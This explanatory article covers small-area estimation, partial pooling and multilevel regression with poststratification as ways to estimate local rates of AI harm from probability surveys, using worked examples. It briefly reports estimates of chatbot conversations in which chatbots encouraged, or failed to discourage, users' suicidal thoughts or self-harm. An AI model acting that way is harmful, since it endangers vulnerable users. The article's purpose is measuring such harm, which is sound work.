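# Small-area estimation from probability surveys as a way to measure AI harm in local subgroups

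## What is being estimated, and why a national survey is too small

Small-area estimation is a set of statistical methods for producing estimates about groups with too few survey respondents for a reliable estimate from their answers alone. A national survey may interview five thousand people and give a reliable figure for the country, yet include only twenty or thirty people from a given county, or none. Small-area methods combine those few answers with a statistical model fitted to the whole survey, and usually with outside data such as a census. Government agencies use them to publish local figures on poverty, unemployment and disease.

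Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, call a subpopulation a small area when its sample is too small for a reliable estimate. The term depends on sample size, not geography, so men over 65 in a large city can be a small area.

In principle, the same methods could estimate how often AI systems harm people in particular places and groups, such as how many young adults in one region lost money to a voice-cloning scam last year or fell ill after following a chatbot's advice. Counts of reported incidents cannot show this, because a raw count also depends on how readily people report and how widely the systems are used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, and calls for prevalence surveys and data from the companies that run the systems to measure harms that are "too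 diffuse, private or personal to be reported".

### The parts of a harm rate

A harm rate is the share of a stated population that suffered a stated harm in a stated period. Mengesha and colleagues divide a question about a harm rate into four parts: Subject (who is at risk), Opportunity (what exposes them), Risk event (which countable event is the harm) and Timeframe. A complete question might be, "Among adults in the region who used an AI chatbot, what share lost money in the past twelve months by acting on a false answer from it?"

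Each part of the definition affects the rate. If "used a chatbot" means at least once in the year, the denominator includes many people who ran little risk, and the rate falls. If the event is receiving a false answer, whether or not it caused harm, the rate will be far higher. A yearly rate of 4% does not imply a quarterly rate of 1%, because the same people may be harmed in more than one quarter. If the same people were harmed every quarter, the quarterly rate would also be 4%.

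It also matters whether the rate counts people or events. Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in their main case study, estimating that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of the total fell from 60% to a third. These figures are rough because they extend data about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers gave only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. The figures also don't show how many people were involved, since one person may account for many conversations, whereas a survey of individuals counts each person once.

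### Residents, users, and users of one product

Any of three populations can serve as the denominator, and the choice can change how places rank. In a hypothetical example, two regions have 1,000 adults each, and we assume for now that only AI users can be harmed.

| Harm rate in the past year | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Among all residents | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |
| Among users of any AI product | 21 of 700 (3.0%) | 18 of 300 (6.0%) |
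| From product X, among its users | 8 of 100 (8.0%) | 10 of 200 (5.0%) |

A health department deciding where to put a helpline needs the rate among residents, which measures the burden on each region and is slightly higher in North. Someone who wants to know how risky it is to use AI in each region needs the rate among users, which is twice as high in South. A regulator looking into product X needs the rate among that product's users, which is higher in North. All three rates are correct, so a headline like "AI harm is highest in South" is hard to interpret without the denominator.

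Analysts often compare a group with everyone else using the relative risk, which *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) defines as the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate in the population. The rate among users in both regions combined is 3.9%, so the relative risk for users in South is about 1.5. The relative risk would also change with a different denominator.

Many AI harms also reach people who do not use AI. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's deliberate use of AI tools. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and other people, whether or not they use AI. For example, an insurer may use an algorithm to decide the claims of someone who has never opened a chatbot, and the victim of a sexual deepfake need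 not use AI. A rate among users leaves out many victims of such harms, so the right denominator is all residents.

A single national factor also cannot convert a rate among residents into a rate among users, because AI use varies between groups. Parikh and colleagues report from a nationally representative survey of 1,163 US adults that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. The survey also illustrates the sample-size problem, since one of its racial categories had 112 people nationwide and the researchers warn against reading much into that group's results.

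*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) turns incident counts into rates by using as denominators the miles that self-driving cars drove in California and, for deepfakes, the popularity of open-source deepfake software. These proxies help compare one year with the next, but because they don't count people, they don't give the share of people in a place who were harmed.

### From a sample to a direct estimate

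Once the population and the harm are defined, the true rate is a fact about a finite set of people. If a region has 40,000 users and 1,600 of them suffered the harm, the rate is 4%. *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping* (Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield, 2021) calls this the prevalence and distinguishes it from the risk, which is the corresponding share in a hypothetical infinite population. A survey estimates the prevalence from a small sample of the region's users.

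A probability survey starts from a sampling frame, the list or procedure the survey organisation uses to select and reach members of the population. A register of postal addresses is a common example. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, because each respondent has a weight of one divided by their chance of selection. A person with a chance of 1 in 10,000 therefore represents 10,000 people. Survey organisations then usually adjust the weights to make up for people who did not respond.

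A direct estimate uses only the subgroup's own respondents. The analyst adds up the weights of those who suffered the harm and divides by the weights of all respondents in the subgroup:

estimated rate = Σ(weight × harm) ÷ Σ(weight), where harm is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

If a region's three respondents have weights of 8,000, 12,000 and 20,000, and only the second reports a harm, the direct estimate of the harm rate is 12,000 ÷ 40,000, or 30%. The method does not rely on any assumption about how one region resembles another, and it is approximately unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average close to the true rate over many repeated samples. But the estimate from a single sample of three respondents may be far from the true rate.

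Weighting also reduces precision. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, define the design effect as the variance of an estimate under the survey's actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample. Unequal weights tend to raise it. So does clustering, or interviewing several people in the same neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. At an illustrative design effect of 1.5, a survey of 5,000 people is about as informative as a simple random sample of 3,333. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, warn against applying one survey's design effect to another without checking.

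### A survey of 5,000 adults and 96 cells

Suppose an invented but realistic survey has 5,000 adult respondents, of whom 2,500 use AI. The client wants the yearly harm rate among users for every combination of 12 regions, 4 age bands and 2 sexes. That makes 96 cells, with about 26 users in each. Suppose also that 4% of users suffered the harm.

The survey estimates the national rate well. About 100 of its 2,500 users, or 4%, report a harm. If the 2,500 were a simple random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 3.2% to 4.8%.

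In a single cell, 4% of 26 people is one person. Suppose further that the true rate is exactly 4% in every cell, so that there is no local variation to find. The chance that none of a cell's 26 respondents suffered the harm is 0.96 multiplied by itself 26 times, or about 35%. Working through the other possibilities gives the map one should expect:

| Harmed respondents in the cell | Rate on the map | Expected number of cells |
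|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33 |
| One | 3.8% | 36 |
| Two | 7.7% | 19 |
| Three or more | 11.5% or higher | 8 |

Purely by chance, a newspaper with this map would find eight "hot spots" with rates nearly three times the national rate or worse, and 33 groups apparently untouched by AI harm. A real hot spot would be hard to pick out, because a cell with a true rate of 8%, twice the average, would reach three cases only about 35% of the time, and even then it would appear alongside about eight false alarms.

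The margins of error would be misleading. The textbook formula gives a standard error of zero for a cell with no cases, so estimates for the 33 cells where the survey provides the least information would look perfectly certain. Official poverty data have a similar problem. In *Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years* (2025), direct estimates vary widely in the smaller groups, and even the estimate of the error appears unreliable for one group with 23 respondents.

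Real cells would also contain unequal numbers of AI users, because AI use varies with age and education, and this would make the map more misleading. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) shows the problem with a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the number of homes measured per county ranged from 1 to 261. In a model where the counties' true levels had no geographical pattern, counties with fewer than about six measurements were still much more likely than the others to land in the top tenth. A map of AI harm would likewise show many of the highest rates, and many of the zeros, in cells where the survey found few users.

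Merging cells into the 12 regions still leaves wide intervals. Each region would have about 208 users, so a region at 4% would have an interval from roughly 1.3% to 6.7%. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points for a direct estimate from 100 respondents. That maximum applies to rates near 50%. At 4%, the margin is just under 4 points, about as large as the rate itself.

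Statistical offices often judge an estimate by its coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the estimate. *Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data* (Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the United Nations, puts the usual ceiling for publication between 0.15 and 0.25, though some offices allow much higher values. In the example, each cell's coefficient of variation is about 0.96. To reach even 0.25, each cell would need 384 users, so the survey would need about 37,000 users, or 74,000 adults. With a design effect of 1.5, it would need about 110,000 adults. Surveys of that size exist, but they are rare and expensive.

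Statistical offices face the same problem in their ordinary work. Malawi's 2019 household survey gives good figures for the country's 32 districts, but Merfeld and colleagues show that 121 of the 420 smaller units within them had no respondents, and the rest had a median of 32 surveyed households. In Nigeria, Fuglstad and colleagues found that a 2018 survey had no observations in 144 of 774 local government areas.

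### What small-area estimation offers

The remedy is usually called "borrowing strength". A model fitted to the whole survey estimates how the outcome varies with age, sex, region and local conditions, and predicts a rate for each cell. The cell's final estimate combines that prediction with the answers of the cell's own respondents, giving the prediction more weight when there are few of them.

US agencies rely on small-area estimation for funding and policy decisions. The Census Bureau's poverty estimates guide the allocation of federal school funding. About 93% of school districts have fewer than 65,000 residents and so get no one-year figure from the bureau's main survey, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FAQs* on the program. In small places, figures from the survey alone are often at or near zero, like the empty cells above. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Local Area Unemployment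 Statistics Estimation Methodology* describes monthly unemployment figures for over 7,500 areas, built from state-level models and administrative counts. The CDC, the federal public health agency, uses a national survey to model 40 health measures and predict them for places as small as a census tract.

Crime and drug use resemble AI harm more closely, because people may never report them to anyone. RTI International's *Small Area Estimation* describes small-area work on the national surveys of drug use and crime victims. The crime survey collects data on about 240,000 people a year, more than twice as many as the enlarged survey imagined above, and statisticians still need models to produce small-area estimates from it.

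These programs have plentiful outside data closely tied to the outcome. The poverty models draw on tax returns and food-assistance records. When the research organisation NORC estimated hearing loss for every US county, it could use Medicare claims with a diagnosis of hearing loss (*The Big Impact of Small Area Estimation*, 2026). AI harm has no comparable data source. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found laws requiring AI incident reports only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York, and all of these laws are narrow.

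How much a model could gain without such data is uncertain. For poverty, Merfeld and colleagues report that adding satellite and other map data to a survey raises precision as much as making the sample three to seven times larger. If AI harm were equally predictable, which nobody has shown, 26 users in a cell would give the precision of a sample of 78 to 182, a great improvement but still well short of 384.

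Whether small-area estimation can measure AI harm therefore depends on the model and the sample. The model has to pool sensibly, which means that its predictors must be related to who is harmed and that it must not smooth away a real local problem. Gelman and Price found that maps of adjusted rates err in the opposite direction from maps of raw rates, with the highest values appearing mostly in well-sampled places. The estimate for a badly harmed group with few respondents can therefore be pulled so close to the average that the problem is missed. The sample, in turn, has to represent the people at risk. If those who suffer the most harm are also the hardest to reach or the least willing to answer, the estimates can be too low in all 96 cells, and pooling will only make them look more precise.

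## How partial pooling works

An analyst could estimate the harm rates of the 96 cells in three ways. With no pooling, each cell keeps its direct estimate, and the map shows many false hot spots and false zeros. With complete pooling, every cell gets the national rate of 4%, which is precise but can't show where harm is more common. Partial pooling, the "borrowing strength" of the previous section, is a compromise that averages each cell's direct estimate with a model's prediction.

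Partial pooling introduces some bias. If a cell's true rate is far above the prediction, its pooled estimate will usually be too low. But pooled estimates vary much less from one sample to the next, and in small cells this usually matters more than the bias.

### The Fay-Herriot model

The standard way to choose the weights comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau, who in 1979 needed income estimates for small places. Theirs is an area-level model, so the analyst fits it to the subgroups' direct estimates and not to individual answers. It has two parts:

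direct estimate = true rate + sampling error, where the sampling error has variance D

true rate = regression prediction + subgroup effect, where the subgroup effect has variance A

D reflects chance variation in the survey sample and falls as the cell's sample grows. A reflects real differences between cells that the regression does not explain, and it does not depend on sample size. The simplest version has no predictors, so the regression predicts the overall mean for every cell.

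The analyst therefore has two imperfect guides to each true rate. The direct estimate misses it with variance D, and the prediction misses it with variance A. The most accurate way to average two independent guides is to weight each by one over its variance. The direct estimate's share is then (1/D) ÷ (1/D + 1/A), which simplifies to:

shrinkage weight = A ÷ (A + D)

pooled estimate = weight × direct estimate + (1 − weight) × prediction

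To continue the example, suppose the true rates in the 96 cells have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so A is 2 squared, or 4. In a cell with 26 users, a rate of 4% gives a sampling variance D of 4 × 96 ÷ 26, or 14.8. The shrinkage weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 14.8), or 0.21. A cell with 3 cases among its 26 users has a direct estimate of 11.5%, which is 7.5 points above the mean. The pooled estimate is the mean plus 0.21 of that gap, or 5.6%.

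If 30 of 260 users report a harm, the direct estimate is again 11.5%, but D is only 1.48, so the weight rises to 0.73 and the pooled estimate to 9.5%. A complex survey design with a design effect of 1.5 lowers the weight for the cell with 26 users to 0.15 and its estimate to 5.2%.

The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error, in percentage points) across all cells in the example, assuming the analyst knows the mean and A.

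| | 26 users per cell | 260 users per cell |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Complete pooling | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Partial pooling | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With 26 users per cell, partial pooling more than halves the error of the direct estimates. But most of that gain comes from ignoring noise. Giving every cell the national rate does almost as well, because 26 answers about an event with a 4% rate contain little information about the local rate.

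According to Rao and Rao, area-level models have two practical advantages. They account for the survey design, because the direct estimates already use the survey weights, and they only need predictors for whole areas, which are easier to find than predictors for individuals. A bad prediction also has little effect in large cells, because as a cell's sample grows, the sampling variance D shrinks towards zero and the weight on the direct estimate approaches 1.

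### Estimating how much the cells differ

In practice the analyst doesn't know A and has to estimate it from the same survey. The direct estimates vary between cells both because the true rates differ and because of sampling error, so their variance should be about A + D. In the example their variance is 18.8, and subtracting the 14.8 due to sampling error gives an estimate of 4 for A. This is the method of moments. The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of A that makes the observed estimates most probable.

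A is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Sampling error alone would give the direct estimates a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the real differences raise it only to 4.3. By a rough calculation, an estimate of A from 96 such cells has a standard error of about 3, nearly as large as A. One survey might give an A of 1 and another an A of 7, and the estimate for the cell with 3 cases in 26 would then be 4.5% or 6.4%, respectively.

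In perhaps one survey in ten, the moment estimate would be zero or negative. Analysts round negative estimates up to zero, and an estimate of zero makes every shrinkage weight zero. The map would show the same rate in all 96 cells, although the true rates differ. Rao and Rao describe an adjusted form of maximum likelihood that avoids this by always giving a positive estimate.

Empirical Bayes and full Bayes handle the uncertainty in A differently. Empirical Bayes puts the single best estimate of A into the formula as if it were the true value. In the example, this gives the small cell a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too low because it leaves out the error in A and in the regression. Statisticians have derived correction terms for both, and the corrections shrink as the number of subgroups grows.

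Full Bayes, or hierarchical Bayes, starts from a prior distribution for A, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. It then averages the results over all plausible values, giving more weight to those that fit the survey better. Suppose, for example, that after seeing the data, A is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 7. The average estimate for the small cell is 5.5%, and the standard error rises to 1.9 points because the three values of A give different estimates. A real analysis averages over a continuous range of values.

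Fuglstad and colleagues note that small-area statisticians have favoured empirical Bayes more than other statisticians have, partly because it used to be easier to compute and partly because it needs no prior for A. Faster software has made computation less of a concern, but avoiding a prior still matters when there are few subgroups. An analyst with 12 regions instead of 96 cells would learn much less about A from the data, so the choice of prior could visibly change the map.

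### Cells with no cases

So far, D has come from the national rate of 4%. Computing each cell's D from its own rate is a serious mistake for rare harms. If a cell has no cases, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero, so D is zero too. The shrinkage weight is then 4 ÷ (4 + 0), or 1, and the model's estimate for the cell is 0%.

| Cases among 26 users | Direct estimate | Pooled, D from the national rate | Pooled, D from the cell's own rate |
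|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 5.6% | 4.7% |

The last column is wrong both for cells that happened to have no cases, which stay at zero, and for cells with several cases, which get a larger D and move further towards the mean. About 37 of the 96 cells would have no cases, and because the errors don't cancel out, the average of the pooled estimates would fall from 4% to about 2.6%.

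This happens with real surveys too. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (Wakefield, Jiang and Wu, 2026) studies wasting, or acute undernutrition, among young children in Zambia. The national rate was 4.2%, close to the rate in the example. Of 115 districts, 3 had no data and another 24 had no usable variance estimate. In 10 of those 24, the survey visited only one cluster of households. In the other 14, every cluster had the same rate, usually zero.

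Their remedy is to add one made-up "phantom" cluster to each problem district, with the national urban or rural rate and an average survey weight. This keeps the variance above zero and barely affects districts with plenty of data.

The fix can also keep the model from discarding a high observed rate. In Lavushimanda district, interviewers visited two clusters and found wasting in 2 of 22 children and 3 of 33. The two rates are identical, at 9.1%, so the variance formula gave zero. The unadjusted model treated the district as if it had no data and predicted a rate of 5.1% from its neighbours. With the phantom cluster, the estimate was 7.4%, and the probability that the district was among the worst fifth rose from 22% to 90%. That probability may be too high, because even a simple random sample of 55 children would, on its own, give a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

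Another way to get a stable D is to set it to the design effect times p(1 − p)/n, as in models reviewed in *Estimating subnational health and demographic indicators using complex survey data* (Gao, 2023). The value of p should come from a larger group or a model's prediction, because using the cell's own direct estimate would make D unstable again. Gao's own method estimates the rates and their variances together, which also accounts for the uncertainty in D.

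### Modelling individual answers

Unit-level models avoid direct estimates altogether. The best known is the nested-error model, which Battese, Harter and Fuller introduced in 1988 to estimate county crop areas from survey and satellite data:

answer = regression prediction for the individual + subgroup effect + individual error

Everyone in a subgroup has the same subgroup effect, but the individual error differs from person to person. The shrinkage weight has the same form as before, except that the variance of the individual error divided by the number of respondents replaces D. For a yes-or-no answer with a rate of 4%, the variance is 384, and dividing it by 26 respondents gives 14.8 again. Without predictors, the two models therefore give the example cell the same weight, 0.21.

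The original model suits continuous outcomes such as crop area. For yes-or-no outcomes such as harm, analysts usually use a logistic version, which models the log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the person's probability of harm. This keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. For the example, the model could be:

log-odds of harm = overall level + region effect + age effect + sex effect + region-by-age effect + other interactions

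A rate of 4% corresponds to log-odds of −3.18. Suppose living in a certain region adds 0.25 to the log-odds, and being in the youngest age band adds 0.40. The predicted rate for young people in that region is then 7.4%. If this combination is riskier than its two parts imply, the region-by-age effect might add another 0.10, raising the predicted rate to 8.1%.

This structure helps because each effect draws on a different amount of data. The survey has about 625 users in each age band, 208 in each region and 52 in each combination of the two, but only 26 in a full cell. The model estimates a separate variance for each set of effects, so it can pool the interactions heavily and the age effects very little. The estimate for a small cell then moves towards a rate that suits its region, age and sex rather than towards the national average.

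A logistic model can also handle cells that have no cases, because it derives the sampling variance from the predicted probability. However, Wakefield and colleagues warn that too much shrinkage is always a concern when data are sparse. Converting the predictions into a rate for a real population requires poststratification, which is explained in the next section.

A basic unit-level model also ignores the survey weights. If the survey deliberately interviewed more people in cities, and city dwellers suffer more harm, the estimates will be too high unless the model includes city residence as a predictor. Gao notes that analysts often don't know all the variables behind the sample design, or how they relate to the outcome. Some methods include the weights in the model, but the results can depend on how the analyst scales them.

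Which of the two kinds of model to use depends largely on how much data each area has. To estimate vaccination rates in Nigeria, Fuglstad and colleagues could use area-level models for the 36 states and the federal capital area, but they needed unit-level models for the 774 local government areas, many of which had no respondents. A survey of AI harm with 26 users per cell and a rare outcome would probably need a unit-level model for the cells, though an area-level model might be enough for the 12 regions.

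### Predictors and neighbours

In either model, adding predictors changes the value that the estimate moves towards. Suppose a regression on age, education and frequency of AI use predicts a rate of 7% for the cell with 3 cases in 26, and that true rates typically differ from such predictions by only 1 point. A is now 1, and the analyst recalculates D at the 7% rate and gets 25. The cell's own data get a weight of 0.04, but the estimate is 7.2%, compared with 5.6% from pooling towards the overall mean.

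Good predictors therefore reduce the influence of a cell's own respondents. This improves the estimate if the regression is right, but it also makes the estimate depend mostly on the regression. If the regression misses a local cause of harm, such as a scam aimed at one town, the estimate will miss it too unless the cell has a large sample.

Location can help when predictors are weak. Spatial models assume that neighbouring areas tend to have similar subgroup effects, so an area with little data moves towards its neighbours. Wakefield and colleagues use a common version:

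subgroup effect = σ × (√(1 − φ) × independent part + √φ × spatial part)

Here σ is the overall standard deviation of the effects, and φ is the share of their variance that is spatially structured. If φ is near 0, location does not help predict an area's effect, and the model reduces to ordinary pooling. If φ is near 1, an area's effect closely follows those of its neighbours. The model estimates φ from the data and can also predict rates for areas with no respondents. Rao and Rao report that spatial models were considerably more precise than direct estimates in African countries where the available predictors, such as satellite images, were weak.

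It is unclear how much pooling across neighbouring areas would help measure AI harm. Neighbouring districts often share causes of wasting, such as food supplies and infections. But a chatbot works much the same way everywhere, and a scam may spread through a language community or a bank's customers rather than from one county to the next. Pooling across similar age groups may turn out to work better than pooling across adjacent regions.

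### When cells are not exchangeable

Partial pooling assumes that cells are exchangeable, meaning that after accounting for the predictors, the analyst has no prior reason to expect one cell's effect to be higher than another's. Swapping the cells' labels would make no difference to the model. The true rates can still differ, but the model treats the remaining differences as random draws from a single distribution, usually a normal one.

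The assumption fails if harm is concentrated in a few unusual groups. Suppose the true rate is 3.6% in 92 of the cells and 13.6% in the other four, where fraudsters have targeted one community. The mean and standard deviation are still 4% and 2 points, so the shrinkage weight is still 0.21. On average, the model would estimate about 6% for the four targeted cells, less than half the true rate. The same A is also too large for the other 92 cells, which all have the same true rate, so some random noise remains in their estimates.

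A more flexible distribution can help, but only if the cells have enough data. Rao and Rao describe "global-local" models, which give each subgroup its own variance as well as a shared one, so that pooling can have little effect on an extreme subgroup. This would work well for a cell with 30 cases among 260 users. Such a result is almost impossible at a true rate of 3.6%, so an analyst who knew there were two kinds of cell would estimate this cell's rate at about 13.6%, while the normal model gives 9.5%.

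When a cell has 3 cases among 26 users, a more flexible model helps little, because samples this small don't contain enough information to pick out the targeted cells. About nine cells would have three or more cases, and only about three of those would be targeted. Even an analyst who knew both rates, and knew that exactly four cells were targeted, would give a cell with 3 cases only a 16% chance of being one of them. Their best estimate of its rate would be 5.2%, slightly below the normal model's 5.6%.

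It would help to know in advance which cells might be different. If police reports suggest that fraudsters are targeting a certain community, the analyst can add membership of that community as a predictor, and the cells then need to be exchangeable only within each group. Wakefield and colleagues similarly guarded against too much shrinkage in Zambia, where direct estimates for the provinces ranged from 2.2% to 8.2%. They gave each province its own level, so that district estimates moved towards the rate in their province rather than the national rate.

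### Pooling in tests of AI systems

Researchers already use these methods to measure how well AI systems perform for different groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested several of the methods on records from 130 US hospitals. They trained a simple model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They then treated another 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the model's true performance in every subgroup.

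They drew 20 samples of 5,000 records from this population and tried to recover the true figures. Combining race, age and gender gave 32 subgroups. Eight of these had fewer than ten people in the sample, and there were only six Hispanic women over 80. The researchers compared direct estimates with those from empirical Bayes, the older James-Stein method (which pulls all estimates towards a common value) and their own structured regression. Their regression includes an effect for each race, age band and gender and for every combination, plus a penalty that shrinks effects the data do not support.

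All three pooling methods were substantially more accurate than direct estimates on six measures of performance, with the largest gains in subgroups of 25 people or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in small subgroups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in large ones. Sharing information about variances also helped. Estimating each subgroup's variance separately produced intervals around the direct estimates that missed the true value far too often.

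A second test, on speech recognition, shows how ignoring clustering in the data can mislead. The researchers had 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, race and gender appeared to interact, meaning that some groups' error rates differed from the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. When they averaged each speaker's recordings, the evidence for an interaction disappeared. A study of AI harm could make the same mistake if it treated conversations from the same person as independent.

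Later work extends the approach. *SureMap* (2024) pools data across several clients' evaluations as well as across subgroups, and was more accurate even with only one additional evaluation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools results across related types of task, so estimates for types with few test questions also draw on results from other types in the same domain.

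Some studies report each group's results separately instead of pooling. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tests a model that predicts hospital deaths and gives separate results for 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Half of these groups had five deaths or fewer. The share of deaths that the model correctly predicted ranged from 33% to 100% across the groups, and the researchers acknowledge that the small size of some groups accounts for part of that range.

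*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) is the most informative later study for a survey of AI harm, because its samples were about as small as those in the example. The researchers estimated how accurately Microsoft's language model phi-4 answered 34 types of question, using about 27 questions of each type, and checked the results against phi-4's answers to all 9,324 questions. Direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and a Fay-Herriot model without predictors barely improved on this. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers added a strong predictor, the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and pooled more strongly between related types of question.

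The researchers tried using the answers of two older models as predictors. The two were about equally good at predicting whether phi-4 would get an individual question right, but one was much better at predicting which types of question phi-4 would do badly on, and using its answers reduced the error more. Likewise, a variable that predicts which individuals suffer AI harm may be of little use if its average hardly differs between cells.

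Kawano and colleagues also estimated users' satisfaction with chatbot responses in 63 categories. With good predictors, the typical error fell from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They suggest that pooling could be even more valuable for rare outcomes, but they did not test one. The categories with the fewest ratings also had the lowest satisfaction. A model with no predictors treats the categories as exchangeable, so it would have pulled the estimates for many of the worst ones up towards the average.

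## Turning model predictions into a rate among AI users

The logistic model in the previous section predicts a harm rate for each type of person, such as young people in one region. A rate for the whole region also depends on how many people of each type live there. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is the standard way to combine these predictions with the population counts. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, applied it to US pre-election polls and compared their estimates for each state with the election results.

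### From predictions to a regional rate

The online tutorial *Introduction to MRP* demonstrates the method on 5,000 respondents to a 2018 US survey, who said whether employers should be able to leave abortion out of their insurance plans. There are three steps:

1. Fit a partially pooled model that predicts a person's answer from their state, age, gender, ethnicity and education.
2. Use the model to predict the level of support in every cell. With 50 states, 6 age bands, 2 genders, 4 ethnic groups and 5 levels of education, there are 12,000 cells.
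3. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by the number of people in it.

The weights come from a poststratification table, which lists the population of every cell. The tutorial takes its table from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. The first row counts 23,948 white men in Alabama who are aged 18 to 29 and did not finish high school. To get an estimate for one state, the analyst averages over that state's 240 cells:

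estimated rate = Σ(N × predicted rate) ÷ ΣN, where N is the number of people in the cell.

At least 7,000 of the 12,000 cells have no respondents. The model can still make predictions for them from its estimated effects of state, age and so on. Older forms of poststratification relied on each cell's own respondents, so they could use far fewer cells.

The table also corrects an unbalanced sample. For example, if a survey deliberately interviews too many city dwellers, the table restores the right proportions, as long as both the table and the model separate city dwellers from everyone else. This works only if the people who took part resemble the others in their cell. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes the usual assumption as simple random sampling within each cell.

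The survey and the table must also contain the same variables. The tutorial's survey recorded religion, but the census data did not, so the basic method cannot use religion. The census does not record whether a person uses AI either, and that omission matters more in a study of AI harm.

### One model for use and one for harm

To make up for this gap in the census, the analyst fits two models. The first uses all respondents to predict u, the share of each cell that uses AI. The second uses only the AI users to predict h, the share of users who suffered the harm. A cell then has N × u users, of whom N × u × h suffered the harm, so:

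rate among users = Σ(N × u × h) ÷ Σ(N × u)

rate among residents = Σ(N × u × h) ÷ ΣN

Take a region with two cells of 1,000 people each:

| | Residents (N) | Use AI (u) | Users harmed (h) | Number of users | Number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1,000 | 70% | 6% | 700 | 42 |
| Old | 1,000 | 20% | 2% | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 900 | 46 |

The harm rate is 46 ÷ 900, or 5.1%, among users and 46 ÷ 2,000, or 2.3%, among residents. Giving the 6% and 2% rates equal weight produces an average of 4%, which is wrong for both populations. It would be right for users only if old people used AI as much as young people.

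An analyst could easily get the wrong figure by surveying only AI users and then weighting them to match the census, which is half young and half old. Researchers do sometimes weight users to the wrong population. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tests simulated survey panels, three of which represent social-media users. The researchers weighted these three to figures for the whole population because they had none for social-media users, although this had little effect on their results.

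Election researchers have long had the same problem, because a census doesn't count voters either. Gelman points out that the share of voters who support a candidate is a ratio of two population quantities. Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer (2017) modelled both turnout and vote preference for each group and weighted the groups by census survey counts in *Predicting 2016 State Election Results with a National Tracking Poll and MRP*. With 9,485 interviews, they correctly predicted the winner in the District of Columbia and every state except Michigan.

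Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, also used a turnout model to turn census counts into expected voters. They then scaled the results to match the number of votes cast in each state. There is no official count of AI users, so an error in their estimated total is harder to notice.

The rate among residents in the example covers only people harmed through their own use of AI. If the harm can also affect non-users, as with sexual deepfakes, the analyst needs a third model to estimate their rate. If 0.5% of the region's 1,100 non-users were victims, the rate among residents would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%.

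### How errors in the use model affect the result

This table shows what would happen if the harm model were exactly right but the use model were not. The first row has the true values, and the other rows show the effects of different errors in the use model.

| Estimated use, young | Estimated use, old | Rate among users | Rate among residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 20% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
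| 70% | 30% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 35% | 10% | 5.1% | 1.2% |

An error of 10 points matters more for the old than for the young when the target is the rate among users. The reason is visible in an approximate formula for the effect of an error in one cell:

change in the rate among users ≈ N × (error in u) × (h − overall rate) ÷ total users

The harm rate among young users, 6%, is close to the overall rate of 5.1%, so adding or removing some of them barely changes the overall rate. Old users have a much lower rate, so counting too many of them lowers the overall rate. If every cell had the same harm rate, errors in u would not affect the rate among users.

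In the last row, the model's use rate is half the true rate in both cells. The rate among users stays the same because the proportions of young and old users are still right, but the rate among residents is half what it should be. A study that measures only the rate among users can therefore rely on a model that estimates total use poorly, as long as the relative sizes of the user groups are right.

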